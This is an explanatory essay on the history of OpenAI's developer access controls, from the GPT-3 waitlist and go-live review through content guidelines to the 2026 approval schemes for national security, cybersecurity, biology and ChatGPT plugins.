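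Launching without approval broke the rules even if the product was harmless. As well as revoking the key immediately, OpenAI could permanently block the developer's account from the API, according to Packt's guide. OpenAI needed a penalty like this because developers who waited for approval would otherwise have been worse off than those who launched without asking.

Revoking access works well against a spammer, but it is a clumsy response when one customer misuses a useful product. With end-user IDs, OpenAI could ask the developer to remove that customer. It could also demand better safeguards and keep revocation as a threat, as it did with AI Dungeon.

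### AI Dungeon and early enforcement

OpenAI permitted and promoted AI Dungeon, and didn't require its maker, Latitude, to use the filters it required of most customers, according to WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). In April 2021, nine months after the game began using GPT-3, OpenAI said a new monitoring system had found that some players were generating sexual stories involving children. OpenAI demanded immediate action. Latitude feared a shutdown and rushed out a filter, which players said flagged even the phrase "8-year-old laptop". By AI Dungeon's own account, Latitude also wrongly banned some players, including for text that the AI had written.

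Latitude's account of the discovery differs from OpenAI's. Latitude says it became aware of such stories and started the conversation with OpenAI. Both accounts could be true if each company noticed the problem separately. WIRED also reports that players had been posting about the problem online since the game's early months, so anyone at OpenAI who read the players' forums could have known about it before the monitoring system existed.

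Adler's interview helps explain why OpenAI was slow. When he joined, he says, the company had rules about what applications could be for but no policy on what their text could contain. A storytelling game could be an acceptable use even though nobody had decided which stories it could tell. Some cases, such as illegal surveillance, were easy to decide. Erotica and violence, especially violence against particular groups, were much harder. Even when OpenAI knew what it wanted to forbid, it lacked classifiers that could reliably detect it. He also recalls that a rival's allowing a use without some safeguard was a "meaningful consideration" in whether OpenAI would allow it too. He doesn't date those decisions, so they may not concern GPT-3.

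Adler's recollection fits the published record. OpenAI added content guidelines to its rules only in November 2021, when it also banned adult content. In a March 2022 post, it admitted that it had taken longer to deal with some misuse because it had no clear policy on it. However, this isn't independent confirmation, because Adler co-wrote that post, as well as the paper on the classifier.

### Hundreds of actors

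OpenAI's main public statement about what its controls caught is a single sentence in that March 2022 post. The company said it had "detected and stopped hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. The examples it gave were spam for dubious medical products and the roleplaying of racist fantasies.

OpenAI said that it hadn't anticipated some kinds of misuse and had underestimated how common others would be. Spam was presumably one it underestimated, since OpenAI had forbidden it on the day the API launched. Racist roleplay is harder to prepare for, because users can do it in a sufficiently open-ended chatbot or story generator that was built for something else, and the person typing may be the only reader. A reviewer worried about political propaganda could easily have approved such a product.

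The misuse OpenAI caught also depended on what it could recognise. Advertisements for miracle cures and racist monologues are often easy to identify, but disinformation is harder to spot. It could therefore have been more common than OpenAI's cases suggest, even if the company was right that people misused GPT-3 in many other ways.

The number of actors OpenAI stopped does not measure how well the go-live review worked. OpenAI did not define "actor", which could mean a developer, a user of somebody else's application or a whole group. If most of them worked in the Playground and never submitted a product, the review had no chance to catch them. If most were customers of approved applications, the review had let through many badly protected products. The total would also rise if OpenAI got better at detecting misuse, and it would leave out anyone the review had deterred or turned away.

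Judging the review would require knowing how many products OpenAI considered and refused, and how often approved ones later broke the rules. A comparison with similar products launched without a review would also help. OpenAI published none of this in 2022. That year it wrote that it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents, but it seems never to have released any that cover the approved applications.

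Markov and colleagues found that 3.4% of texts randomly sampled from OpenAI's traffic had at least one undesired label, which is the closest thing to a rate. The sample was apparently about 6,000 texts, so roughly 200 had one. Sexual content was the most common category, at 1.49%.

Even that figure is weak evidence about approved applications, because the paper doesn't separate their traffic from the Playground's, and a text with an undesired label was not necessarily a violation. For example, the labellers would have marked "I will kill you" as violence, though the paper notes that it might be acceptable in fiction. The categories also leave out spam and deception, so an advertisement for a fake cancer cure, which is very close to OpenAI's own example of misuse, could have counted as safe.

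In his 2025 essay, which DT Next reprinted, Adler urged OpenAI to publish regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter. He complained that the company had just released some figures on users in distress, but without earlier ones that would show whether matters had improved.

OpenAI now also publishes case studies of misuse. One from June 2026 describes a ban on a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, whose operators posed as Americans and generated posts criticising data centres (OpenAI, 2026). The operators had used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to get around OpenAI's ban on access from China. These case studies give far more detail about individual offenders than the 2022 post did, but they do not show how many of the applications OpenAI approved in 2020 and 2021 led to misuse.

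## What changed when the waitlist ended in November 2021

On 18 November 2021, OpenAI ended the waitlist for GPT-3, and anyone in a supported country could sign up and start sending prompts the same day. Before then, the developer of the email tool might have spent months waiting to find out whether GPT-3 could write a decent email. Now a new developer could test that in an afternoon. OpenAI still had to review the tool before it could have more than five users.

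Some press coverage blurred the distinction between getting access to the API and getting approval to launch a product. Voicebot's *OpenAI Ends GPT-3 API Waitlist* (2021) reported the end of "the application and waitlist system" and said OpenAI no longer needed to approve access individually. That was true of access, but a reader could have concluded that anyone could now launch a product. IT Pro's *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available* said it was unclear whether OpenAI would still review projects one by one, and IT Pro had received no answer from the company when it published the article. OpenAI was partly to blame, because its announcement mentioned the review only in passing, among the things its safety work allowed it to do. Axios did report that developers would still need approval for "production-scale applications", but that phrase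 suggests large applications, and the requirement covered anything with more than five users.

The list of supported countries became the main restriction on who could experiment. It left out Cuba, Iran and Russia, among others, according to AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021). James Kobielus, an analyst at the consultancy TDWI, told AIwire that several excluded countries were known sponsors of terrorism, but he asked what OpenAI's criteria were and who applied them. He also asked whether OpenAI would remove a country from the list if its government supported developers who abused the API. OpenAI had not explained how it chose the countries. Location is also a poor guide to intentions, since spammers can live in supported countries and students in excluded ones.

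### The content guidelines

On 15 November, three days before the waitlist ended, OpenAI renamed its use case guidelines "usage guidelines", changed the lists of almost-always approved and disallowed uses, and added a section of content guidelines, according to its changelog. The content guidelines prohibited nine kinds of text, whereas the older rules had mostly covered what an application was for.

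| Kind of content | What OpenAI prohibited |
|---|---|
| Hate | Text that expresses or encourages hatred of people for their identity |
| Harassment | Text meant to bully, threaten or harass someone |
| Violence | Text that glorifies violence or celebrates people's suffering or humiliation |
| Self-harm | Text that encourages or depicts suicide, cutting, eating disorders and the like |
| Adult | Text meant to arouse, or to promote sexual services, with an exception for sex education and wellness |
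| Political | Text for campaigns or for influencing the political process in other ways |
| Spam | Bulk messages that nobody asked for |
| Deception | False or misleading text, including fraud and disinformation |
| Malware | Attempts to produce viruses, ransomware and other harmful software |

Much of this was not new. OpenAI had ruled out spam and harassment at the launch in 2020, and it wrote in the announcement that hate speech "remains prohibited". But developers now had a list of what their products must not produce, which probably mattered more once OpenAI let people in without reviewing them first. The developer of the card game had learned which jokes were acceptable by talking to someone at OpenAI, whereas a person who signed up on 18 November might never talk to anyone there.

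The rule applied to users who "knowingly" generated such text. This was more lenient than the treatment of some AI Dungeon players, whom the game's maker, Latitude, had banned for passages the AI wrote unprompted. The rule was stricter for developers, who also could not allow other people to knowingly generate the nine kinds of text. Under a literal reading, a developer could break the rule without knowing it if a customer deliberately used the product to write threats. OpenAI left some room for research, and said it worked with people who wanted to use the API to study these harms.

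### The ban on adult content

OpenAI presented the ban on adult content as an addition, explaining that its system was "not currently able to reliably discern harmful from acceptable use". OpenAI thus accepted that it was banning some harmless text, but said it intended to allow acceptable uses in some categories as its filters improved.

AI Dungeon shows why the distinction was difficult. Software can detect sexual text fairly easily, but it may have to follow the whole story to determine whether a character is a child. The character's age might have come up 20 messages earlier, or never. Latitude's rushed attempt at such a filter had raised many false alarms. If OpenAI banned all sexual text, its classifier no longer had to determine anyone's age, but the ban also restricted writers of ordinary adult romance.

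Kobielus thought the ban was too broad. He pointed out that governments had once banned *Ulysses* and *Lady Chatterley's Lover* for passages that might fit OpenAI's description. The ban could cover such passages even if a novelist hadn't "meant to arouse" readers, because OpenAI gave descriptions of sexual activity as an example of what it prohibited, and a classifier can't detect a writer's intent. The comparison with state censorship is weaker, because those governments stopped people from selling the books, while OpenAI only stopped them from writing such scenes with its model.

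Adler, the former product safety lead, has described the events behind the decision. "An uncomfortable amount of this traffic was devolving into all sorts of sexual fantasies," he told WIRED, as quoted in GMX's *Former OpenAI product safety lead concerned about ChatGPT introducing erotic content*. In his essay, which DT Next reprinted, he wrote that the team's main worry was users' emotional attachment to chatbots, a reason OpenAI left out of its announcement. The two reasons are compatible, since both involve a lack of tools. But a better classifier would have removed the problem OpenAI described in public and done little for a lonely user who was becoming attached to a chatbot through conversations that passed every filter.

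OpenAI has still not found a solution it trusts. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. The company dropped the plan in March 2026 after investors and staff raised safety concerns, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026). One difficulty was that ChatGPT guessed users' ages wrong more than 10% of the time. If it misjudged minors that often, it would treat more than 100,000 of every million as adults.

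### Which safeguards could replace a check on applicants

OpenAI attributed the end of the waitlist to "safety progress". It named models that followed instructions better, special tools for answering questions, the content filter, the go-live review and its monitoring. The waitlist had been a weak check, but it let OpenAI turn away people with bad intentions before they used the model, which most of the listed improvements do not do.

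A few months later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI trained its instruction-following models. Contractors wrote good responses to a range of prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those responses. The contractors then ranked several of the model's responses to the same prompt. OpenAI used these rankings to train a second model to predict which response people would prefer, then trained GPT-3 further to produce responses that this second model scored highly. People preferred the result, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should have come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

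The results on toxic text were more mixed. InstructGPT produced about 25% less of it than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful answer, but about the same amount without that request. When the team explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. The versions on offer in November 2021 were probably earlier ones, so the figures may not apply to them exactly, but the pattern makes sense because a model trained to do what people ask is also more useful to people who ask for something harmful. The models therefore made it slightly more important to know who a developer was, even though they made well-meaning developers' products safer.

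OpenAI's "Answers" tool let GPT-3 draw on a developer's own documents, which made it less likely to invent a refund policy, for example. This helped only if the documents were true, and someone who wanted a chatbot to spread a false rumour could supply documents that repeated it. OpenAI later found methods that worked better and scheduled the tool for removal on 3 December 2022, according to a copy of its help articles on Hugging Face.

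A content filter examines text, so it can catch a racist rant regardless of who requested it. That makes it a better substitute for vetting than the new models were, at least for hate, harassment, violence, self-harm and adult content, where the words often reveal the problem. It is much less useful for the other four kinds of prohibited content. A polite advertisement becomes spam when someone sends it to 50,000 strangers, and a speech supporting a candidate may have been written for a campaign or for a school assignment. Recognising deception requires knowledge of the facts. OpenAI said it was testing filters for specific kinds of content with some customers, but it didn't say which kinds.

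OpenAI had reviewed applications since 2020, so the go-live review was not new, but it is a good reason to think the waitlist was dispensable. Someone who got access with bad intentions still couldn't release a product to the public without showing it to OpenAI. The review did not cover people who wanted only the text and never submitted an application.

For people who could now join without a review, OpenAI had to rely on monitoring what they did. Of the safeguards it listed, only monitoring could largely replace the waitlist. Prompts showed what a person was actually doing, whereas an applicant could lie on a form. But OpenAI could act only after the person had generated some harmful text.

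Ending the waitlist also made it harder to punish users caught by the monitoring. Before, a spammer who lost an account might have waited months for another. Voicebot reported that new users now needed only to submit an email address, so if OpenAI checked nothing else, the same spammer could have returned within minutes under a new address. OpenAI could have made this harder by recognising the spammer's payment card or giving new accounts a small quota, but it didn't discuss the problem in the announcement.

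Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice president for product and partnerships, told Axios that the rate of misuse the company had identified so far had "been really, really low". This is only limited reason to relax the rules, because almost all users at that point had come through the waitlist. The waitlist may have kept misuse low by deterring or excluding many bad actors, in which case misuse might have risen once it ended. The rate also depended on what OpenAI counted as misuse, which may not have included most sexual text, because OpenAI hadn't yet banned adult content in general.

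### How much the API had grown

The most detailed growth figures date from March 2021, eight months before the waitlist ended. OpenAI then counted over 300 apps, tens of thousands of developers and 4.5 billion generated words a day. Most of the developers were in North America, Europe, Asia and Australia, and many had no traditional background in AI or software engineering. Some told the company that using its API was their first programming experience.

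A few large customers probably accounted for much of the traffic. If the 300 applications had generated all of it, each would have averaged 15 million words a day, 40 times as many as the 500-user email tool. Most products built by people new to programming would have generated far fewer.

It is hard to tell how much the API grew between March and November. OpenAI used the phrase "tens of thousands of developers" again in its November announcement, which could mean either no growth or a fourfold increase. VentureBeat repeated the March figures in its report on the change. AIwire wrote that people had used the API in "thousands of applications", but a week later TechTalks' *What you should know about developing GPT-3 applications* put the number in the hundreds, as did Ouyang and colleagues in March 2022. Perhaps AIwire's figure included prototypes. OpenAI also told AIwire that Disney, IBM,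 Twitter, Salesforce, Cisco and Intel were among the companies developing with GPT-3.

The March figures allow a rough estimate of revenue. At about three quarters of a word per token, 4.5 billion words a day are 6 billion tokens. If Davinci had written all of them at $60 per million tokens, OpenAI would have earned $360,000 a day, or about $131 million a year. TechTalks reports that the cheapest GPT-3 model cost 75 times less, so the same text would have brought in less than $2 million a year. The real figure was somewhere in between, adjusted up for charges on prompts and down for users who paid nothing.

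### Did better safeguards end the waitlist?

OpenAI had said in June 2020 that it would start with few users and broaden access over time, so the waitlist was always meant to be temporary. When OpenAI announced the end of the waitlist in November 2021, it credited its safeguards. In March 2022 it wrote more specifically that it had grown more confident in its ability to detect and respond to misuse. No one at the company is on record giving a different explanation for the timing.

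The later explanation is better than the original because it leaves out the models and question-answering tools and focuses on what could replace a check on applicants. Some evidence supports it. OpenAI said a new monitoring system had uncovered the stories about children in AI Dungeon that April, which the company could not have learned from an application form. Axios also reported in November that OpenAI had built automated tools to identify problematic text.

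However, OpenAI published nothing that would let outsiders judge whether its confidence was justified, such as how much misuse its tools caught or how quickly it responded. Adler recalled that its early content filter had been very inaccurate. The adult content ban is ambiguous evidence. A company that only wanted more customers might not have banned a popular use of its product. But OpenAI imposed the ban because its safeguards were not good enough, and its hope of selling to Disney gave it commercial reasons to avoid erotica too.

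### Commercial growth

OpenAI plainly lost business because of the waitlist. "If anything, they intentionally stunted growth by withholding it," Bakz Awan, who makes YouTube videos about GPT-3, told Voicebot, though he meant this as praise. Few developers ever launched a product. In March there were at most about 15 live applications for every thousand developers, so another 10,000 developers might have launched about 150 more. One of those could have become OpenAI's next very large customer, and nobody could have predicted which.

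Axios described the end of the waitlist as a step in OpenAI's evolution from a nonprofit research centre into a company working to license its products, and said it should help the business grow. Welinder said only that "a lot of value can come from getting more developers to build solutions", which could mean value to OpenAI, its customers or the public. He also argued that wider use was good for safety, because OpenAI could start "when the stakes are low in some sense" and build its tools and experience before the stakes rose.

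This argument is reasonable if OpenAI could notice what went wrong and correct it in time. Welinder may well have believed it, even though it also suited OpenAI's commercial interests by allowing the company to count every new customer as a contribution to safety research.

Karen Hao's 2025 book on OpenAI, *Empire of AI*, supports the commercial explanation in general terms. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Hao describes leaders who took the success of the GPT-3 API as a sign that they should push to commercialise larger models, and safety staff who kept asking for tighter controls on the product and were largely overruled. The guide doesn't connect any of this with the waitlist, so it makes a commercial motive more plausible without showing that it was the deciding reason for ending the waitlist.

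OpenAI could also use newcomers' prompts as training data, which it did not mention in the announcement. It trained its instruction-following models largely on prompts that people typed into the Playground, after notifying them that it might do so. Ouyang and colleagues used at most 200 prompts from each user, so they needed many different people. They acknowledged that the waitlist had made this group unrepresentative, because OpenAI had started it with its own employees, "biasing the ultimate group toward our own networks". The contractors also wrote some of the early training prompts, based on use cases that people had described in their waitlist applications. Opening the API would have given OpenAI a larger and more varied supply of prompts, but there is no evidence that it ended the waitlist for this purpose.

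### Competition

The timing suggests that OpenAI may have ended its waitlist in response to competition. When AI21 Labs launched Jurassic-1 in August 2021, it allowed "anyone to sign up and immediately start querying" the model, according to its *Announcing AI21 Studio and Jurassic-1 Language Models*. On 15 November, Cohere opened its own service to the public, with usage guidelines and a warning that customers who broke them could lose access, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rival Cohere launches language model API* (2021). Two days later, Google Cloud (2021) announced a partnership to supply Cohere with computing power. OpenAI ended its waitlist the next day. Microsoft had also recently launched a service that offered GPT-3 to large companies.

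AI21's launch is a more plausible influence on OpenAI's decision to open its API than Cohere's, because OpenAI had three months to react to it. OpenAI published its new content guidelines on the day Cohere launched and must have written them earlier, so it could hardly have made the decision in response to that week's news. It might still have chosen the date with Cohere in mind. By the autumn, a developer who was tired of waiting for GPT-3 could start using a comparable model the same day.

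OpenAI's rivals were not clearly cheaper. Cohere charged up to 12 cents to process or generate 10,000 characters, while OpenAI charged about 15 cents for Davinci and 1.5 cents for Curie. Cohere did not disclose the size of its models, but Paul Bellow, who built a fantasy game content generator on GPT-3, guessed in TechTalks that they were about as large as GPT-J, a free, downloadable model. He thought models of that size were roughly as good as Curie. If he was right about both, Cohere's highest price was eight times what OpenAI charged for similar quality.

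GPT-J weakened the case for the waitlist more than it threatened OpenAI's business. Matt Shumer, whose company makes writing tools, told TechTalks that complex prompts were far harder to get working on GPT-J than on Davinci, but that it could handle most uses passably and might cost less to run. That quality is probably good enough for a propagandist who needs thousands of short comments. Once such a person could download GPT-J, keeping them out of GPT-3 prevented less harm than it had in June 2020, while honest developers still waited just as long. OpenAI could reasonably have used this as a safety argument for ending the waitlist, but it did not. Welinder didn't seem to regard the free models as equals, either. He said in *Peter & Boris*, a Weights & Biases podcast episode from early 2022, that there was no open-source version of OpenAI's biggest or best models, and that this was why some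 teams switched to its API.

Bill Weinberg, an open-source strategist, told AIwire that ending the waitlist was a sign of OpenAI's confidence in "its ability to compete", but he was guessing from outside the company. The closest thing to inside evidence is Adler's recollection that OpenAI took rivals' rules into account when deciding which uses to permit, but he wasn't talking about the waitlist.

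OpenAI also risked losing customers who already had access. By its own account, AI Dungeon changed its main AI provider after the dispute over filters, and AI21 later named AI Dungeon's maker, Latitude, as a customer in a press release. But OpenAI made its content rules stricter that November, rather than relaxing them as it would have if such departures had been its main worry.

Competition explains the end of the waitlist better than it explains the content rules, because the wait was OpenAI's biggest disadvantage against its rivals. AI21 let people experiment immediately but reviewed requests for the custom models that heavy users needed, and OpenAI's system looked rather similar after 18 November. But a company concerned only with safety might also have ended the waitlist. OpenAI learned little from it about what people would do with GPT-3, but could at least examine a product in the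 go-live review, which it kept for another 11 months.

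## The end of approval before launch and where it is still required

OpenAI had given the go-live review as one of its reasons for ending the waitlist, but less than a year later it dropped the review as well. It did so in steps, which it recorded in the changelog of its usage policies. On 19 January 2022 it simplified its rules for copywriting and article writing, probably influenced by the pilot study in which length limits barely affected violations. On 9 March it turned the review into "App Review", with a shorter form, and on 7 June it reorganized its rules by type of application, with requirements for each. From 25 October, developers could launch without waiting for an answer. On 9 November, three weeks before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI stopped asking them to register their applications at all.

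The June change probably made the October one possible. Developers who can look up their category and read the requirements can judge their own product fairly well. OpenAI had written in March that it wanted safety requirements to be effective and clear to developers while "minimizing excessive friction", and waiting for a reviewer was an obvious source of friction.

OpenAI still accepted approval before launch in principle. *Best practices for deploying language models*, a joint statement by Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs from June 2022, lists it among the ways a provider might enforce its rules.

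### From OpenAI's decision to the developer's declaration

Between 25 October and 9 November, developers seem to have used a form called App Registration. OpenAI let them launch as soon as they submitted it. OpenAI had asked for much more on the older form.

| | Pre-Launch Review Request | App Registration |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | After OpenAI approved the product | After the developer submitted the form |
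| Description | Up to five lines, plus the closest category | About two sentences |
| Video | Up to two minutes per feature, with at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input | Under two minutes in total, showing the main features |
| Safeguards | Input and output limits, sample prompts and measures against misuse | Any that the developer wanted to point out |
| Compliance | The developer confirmed having read the guidelines, and OpenAI judged the product | The developer confirmed that the product complied |

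The last row shows the most important difference. On the older form, developers could answer truthfully and leave difficult questions to OpenAI, such as whether a storytelling game was too open-ended. The new form required developers to answer such questions themselves, and they could honestly get them wrong. It included a box for developers who could not comply or had something else to explain, but OpenAI did not say how it would treat their answers.

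The new video also revealed less about misuse, because OpenAI no longer told developers to show an inappropriate request. They could film the email tool writing three polite messages and stop there. OpenAI still called the process a review, and its staff could presumably watch the video later and object, but by then the tool might have had thousands of users.

Developers on OpenAI's forum quickly noticed that they now carried the risk. In *New Open AI App Review Process*, one called the change "a sort of self-assessment" and expected developers who broke the rules to lose what they had invested. Another liked the speed but worried about spending months on an app and learning only after release that they had misunderstood how the rules applied to it. This developer wanted the option of approval in principle before launch. A refusal after launch would also take a working product away from its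 customers.

ChatGPT was a general-purpose chatbot open to the public, which OpenAI would have been very unlikely to approve from an outside developer in 2021. There is no evidence that OpenAI dropped the review to prepare for ChatGPT, and it could not have known how popular the chatbot would be. But it would have been awkward for OpenAI to offer such a product while still refusing to let other companies do the same.

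### Why OpenAI preferred monitoring

Many people learned of the change only on 1 March 2023, when OpenAI began selling access to the model behind ChatGPT. In *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, OpenAI listed the end of the review among the improvements of the previous six months and credited better automated monitoring for it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, presented it as one of several changes in developers' favour in a tweet reproduced by Gizmodo (2023).

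An OpenAI spokesperson gave a second reason in TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data*, saying that "the overwhelming majority of apps were approved during the vetting process". This is the closest OpenAI came to publishing an approval rate. If the rate was 95%, for example, its staff would have reviewed 20 apps for every one they stopped.

But a high approval rate does not show that the review achieved little. Some developers may have added a rate limit or a filter because a reviewer asked for one, and their applications would still count as approvals. The pair who gave up on their Polish product descriptions never applied, so they would not appear in the figures. The spokesperson also said that developers had queued to have an "app idea in concept" approved, which makes the old process sound more superficial than it was, since the older form required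 them to show the application running.

Still, reviewing every product takes staff time even when nearly all of them are harmless. In the first year OpenAI may have made four or five decisions a day, which one person could have handled in a morning at half an hour each. A hundred times as many would have required about 28 full-time reviewers. OpenAI had reason to expect rapid growth, because the new model cost $2 per million tokens, compared with the roughly $60 listed for Davinci on the old review form. The email tool's 30 million tokens a month would have cost $60 instead of $1,800. At the new price, many products that had been too expensive to run became worth building.

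Monitoring scales much better than approval before launch, because software can score a million requests almost as easily as a thousand. It also covers real use, including the email tool's rare failures, which a short video would almost certainly miss. If the tool produced five harmful emails a day, software that checked every request could find one on the first day.

How soon OpenAI finds a problem depends on how much it checks. If it looked at a random 1% of the tool's requests, it would see a harmful email about once every 20 days, and by then the tool would have written around 100 of them. Even with perfect monitoring, OpenAI would find the first one only after the model had written it. A reviewer could have prevented some of these emails by noticing an obvious design flaw before launch, such as letting anonymous users type any instruction.

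The two methods therefore catch different faults, but OpenAI abolished the general review for everyone rather than keeping both for the riskiest products. It could have let a tool that tags musicians launch immediately and still reviewed chatbots for lonely people. TechCrunch points to a commercial reason, as OpenAI was under growing pressure to make a profit after Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment, and automation let it accept more developers. One of the first products on the new model was My AI, a customisable chatbot for Snapchat's paying users. OpenAI had only occasionally approved social chatbots under the old review.

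### Where OpenAI requires approval in 2026

Most developers still launch without asking OpenAI for approval. A later reply in the forum thread *How to get a review of an app idea before it's built?*, where a developer had asked about fantasy violence, explains that OpenAI no longer needs to approve a use case in advance. The email tool would not need approval today, and neither would a product that scores job applications. OpenAI forbids developers to automate decisions that materially affect someone's employment without human review, but it does not check before launch that a product includes this review.

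For some uses, however, OpenAI has brought approval back or introduced new checks.

| Check in 2026 | What OpenAI mainly vets |
|---|---|
| Services that give third parties direct access to its models | The product |
| National security, intelligence and law enforcement uses | The organisation and the purpose, and for weapons targeting also the product |
| Exceptions to other usage rules | The organisation, the purpose and the safeguards |
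| Identity and business verification for the API | The person or organisation |
| Trusted access for cybersecurity | The person or organisation, and the purpose |
| Trusted access for biology | The organisation and the purpose |
| Listing in the ChatGPT directory | The product, after a check on the developer's identity |

The first two requirements are part of the usage policies that took effect on 20 November 2026. Anyone who runs a "model-access intermediary platform", or another service through which third parties reach OpenAI's models directly, needs prior approval. Using a model to power an application's features does not by itself trigger the requirement. A site that resells access to many companies' models would clearly fall under the rule, while the email tool would not. It is less clear whether the rule covers a writing app with a blank text box and a menu of models.

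The new rule is close to OpenAI's old objection to "Playground-like" products. OpenAI does not explain the rule in its policies, but monitoring probably works poorly on such services. Thousands of unrelated customers may send requests through one account, and a customer OpenAI bans can try another intermediary. In the same revision, OpenAI tightened its ban on using its models' output to train competing models. Someone collecting that output through a reseller would be hard to identify.

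In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI also accepts that its "visibility may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings, so it has to decide more before the work begins. It first assesses the partner. It expects to work with the United States and its allies, but it also considers democratic governance, human rights and oversight. Even for eligible partners, it rules out some uses, such as mass domestic surveillance and automated decisions that someone meets the legal standard for arrest.

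OpenAI reviews weapons targeting case by case and does not prohibit it outright. It considers what part the system plays in choosing targets, how close the system is to the use of force, and whether people can effectively manage it. A reviewer could not answer these questions from the customer's name and stated purpose, because the answers depend on how the product works.

OpenAI published these principles in July 2026 with *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), and compares its decisions under them to "case law" that will make the rules clearer over time. It promises to share the precedents within the company, as far as law and security permit, but not with the public. Developers complained about a similar lack of disclosure in 2021, when they asked for examples of approved and refused requests and got none. Secrecy is easier to justify for an intelligence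 agency's application than for a card game, but outsiders again cannot tell whether OpenAI treats similar cases alike.

A partner can also ask for an exception to certain other usage rules. OpenAI considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's compliance commitments. These factors resemble the questions OpenAI listed in September 2020, but the result is narrower because an exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. OpenAI may put these limits in a written contract.

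### Identity checks and trusted access

OpenAI now asks for stronger proof of identity for some models and features than it did on the waitlist form. Singh (2025) reports in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* that the company introduced this check to reduce unsafe use, and that it applies to organisations using the API.

OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes the current checks. For an identity check, a person photographs an original government ID and may have to take a selfie. For a business check, the applicant supplies the organisation's legal name and address, and sometimes a tax number or official documents. OpenAI may also ask what the organisation does or how it intends to use the service, but it does not test the organisation's product. Anyone who fails keeps the access they already had.

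Each individual can verify only one account or organisation. This makes it harder for a spammer to come back with a new email address, as they could have done after the waitlist ended. Verification gives OpenAI little information about what an honest-looking customer will do, and OpenAI warns that some products still need separate approval after it.

OpenAI still requires approval for some cybersecurity uses, because a harmful request and a useful one can be worded identically. A company may want a working attack on its own software to test a repair, and a criminal may want the same code to break in. A classifier that reads only the text cannot distinguish the two requests. OpenAI's standard models therefore block most cybersecurity prompts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Daybreak, which OpenAI launched in May 2026, removes many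 of those blocks for people OpenAI has approved.

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* gives new customers a sample request to test their access. They ask a model to write a working attack on a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. With the right approval and settings, the model may write the attack and confirm that it fails against patched software. Otherwise, the model may refuse and offer to write a program that only checks for the flaw.

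Daybreak has two levels. Blue is for everyday defence, such as analysing malware and checking patches, and individuals can apply for it. Red covers advanced tests of systems and is open only to approved businesses, which need further approval to use the most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI weighs each applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use, and how far the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. OpenAI forbids customers to build Daybreak into anything they offer to outsiders, so it has no customer-facing product to review.

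Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals go through a government ID check and other identity checks like those banks use. OpenAI also requires them to be adults and to log in with a physical security key. The key makes it harder to resell access, as the seller on Fiverr had done with GPT-3, because a password alone is no longer enough for a buyer. An approved person could still hand over the key.

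OpenAI found a technical fault in its identity verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, and told their owners to apply again. It did not publish how many accounts it had removed access from or whether anyone had misused the access.

For biology, OpenAI vets institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an applicant to prove its identity and have a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. An approved institution may use its access only for the legitimate research described in its application, and must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. The institution therefore does much of the supervision, as professors did in the academic programme of 2020, but now has contractual duties.

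GPT-Rosalind, a separate model for life sciences, has its own application process. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) sets three tests: whether the research has a clear public benefit, whether the organisation has controls against misuse, and whether it can restrict access to approved users. OpenAI first offered the model to companies in the United States, and since September 2026 has accepted eligible organisations worldwide.

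### Review for the ChatGPT directory

The nearest successor to the old go-live review is the review of plugins, add-ons that let ChatGPT use another company's service. OpenAI began accepting submissions to a public directory in December 2025, as announced in *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*. A refusal keeps a plugin out of the directory but does not stop its developer from building a product on the API.

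According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, developers first verify their identity and upload a package, which software scans for problems. If the plugin connects to the developer's own server, they also supply a video, a test account, five requests the plugin should handle and three it should not. For a note-taking plugin, OpenAI's examples of requests it should not handle include transferring $100 and deleting all the user's notes. The developer then confirms that the plugin meets OpenAI's policies, and reviewers approve or reject it. Developers can appeal.

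OpenAI's review of ChatGPT apps corrects two weaknesses of the 2021 review. Reviewers can use the product themselves instead of relying on a recording, and OpenAI scans the developer's server every day after publication. If the developer adds a tool, ChatGPT cannot use it until OpenAI approves it. But the daily scan seems to examine mainly the tools' descriptions. OpenAI does not host the software behind them, so the developer of a tool that searches notes could start saving every query without changing its description.

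OpenAI also judges plugins on much more than safety, which was the main purpose of the 2021 review. Its *Plugin guidelines* say that a plugin must offer something ChatGPT cannot already do, suit users as young as 13, carry no advertisements, and sell nothing but physical goods. Some of these rules protect users, while others help make OpenAI's selection of plugins more appealing.

The wait has sometimes been far longer than the two business days OpenAI aimed for in 2021. In the forum thread *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup*, a developer asked whether to keep expecting 60 to 90 days, and the person who replied acknowledged "a huge point of frustration". Another developer, who signed as Jonathan, had just had the same app rejected for the fourth time. OpenAI had told him that a tool had the wrong label but not which tool. The current guide explains how to see the automated findings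 for each tool, which should reduce some of that guessing.

Some of the delay seems to have come after OpenAI tested the apps. In *I submitted an app, how long should the review process take?*, one developer could see that the reviewer had logged in to the test account many days before the decision arrived. Another had waited about 30 days, although OpenAI appeared to have tried the app soon after receiving it.
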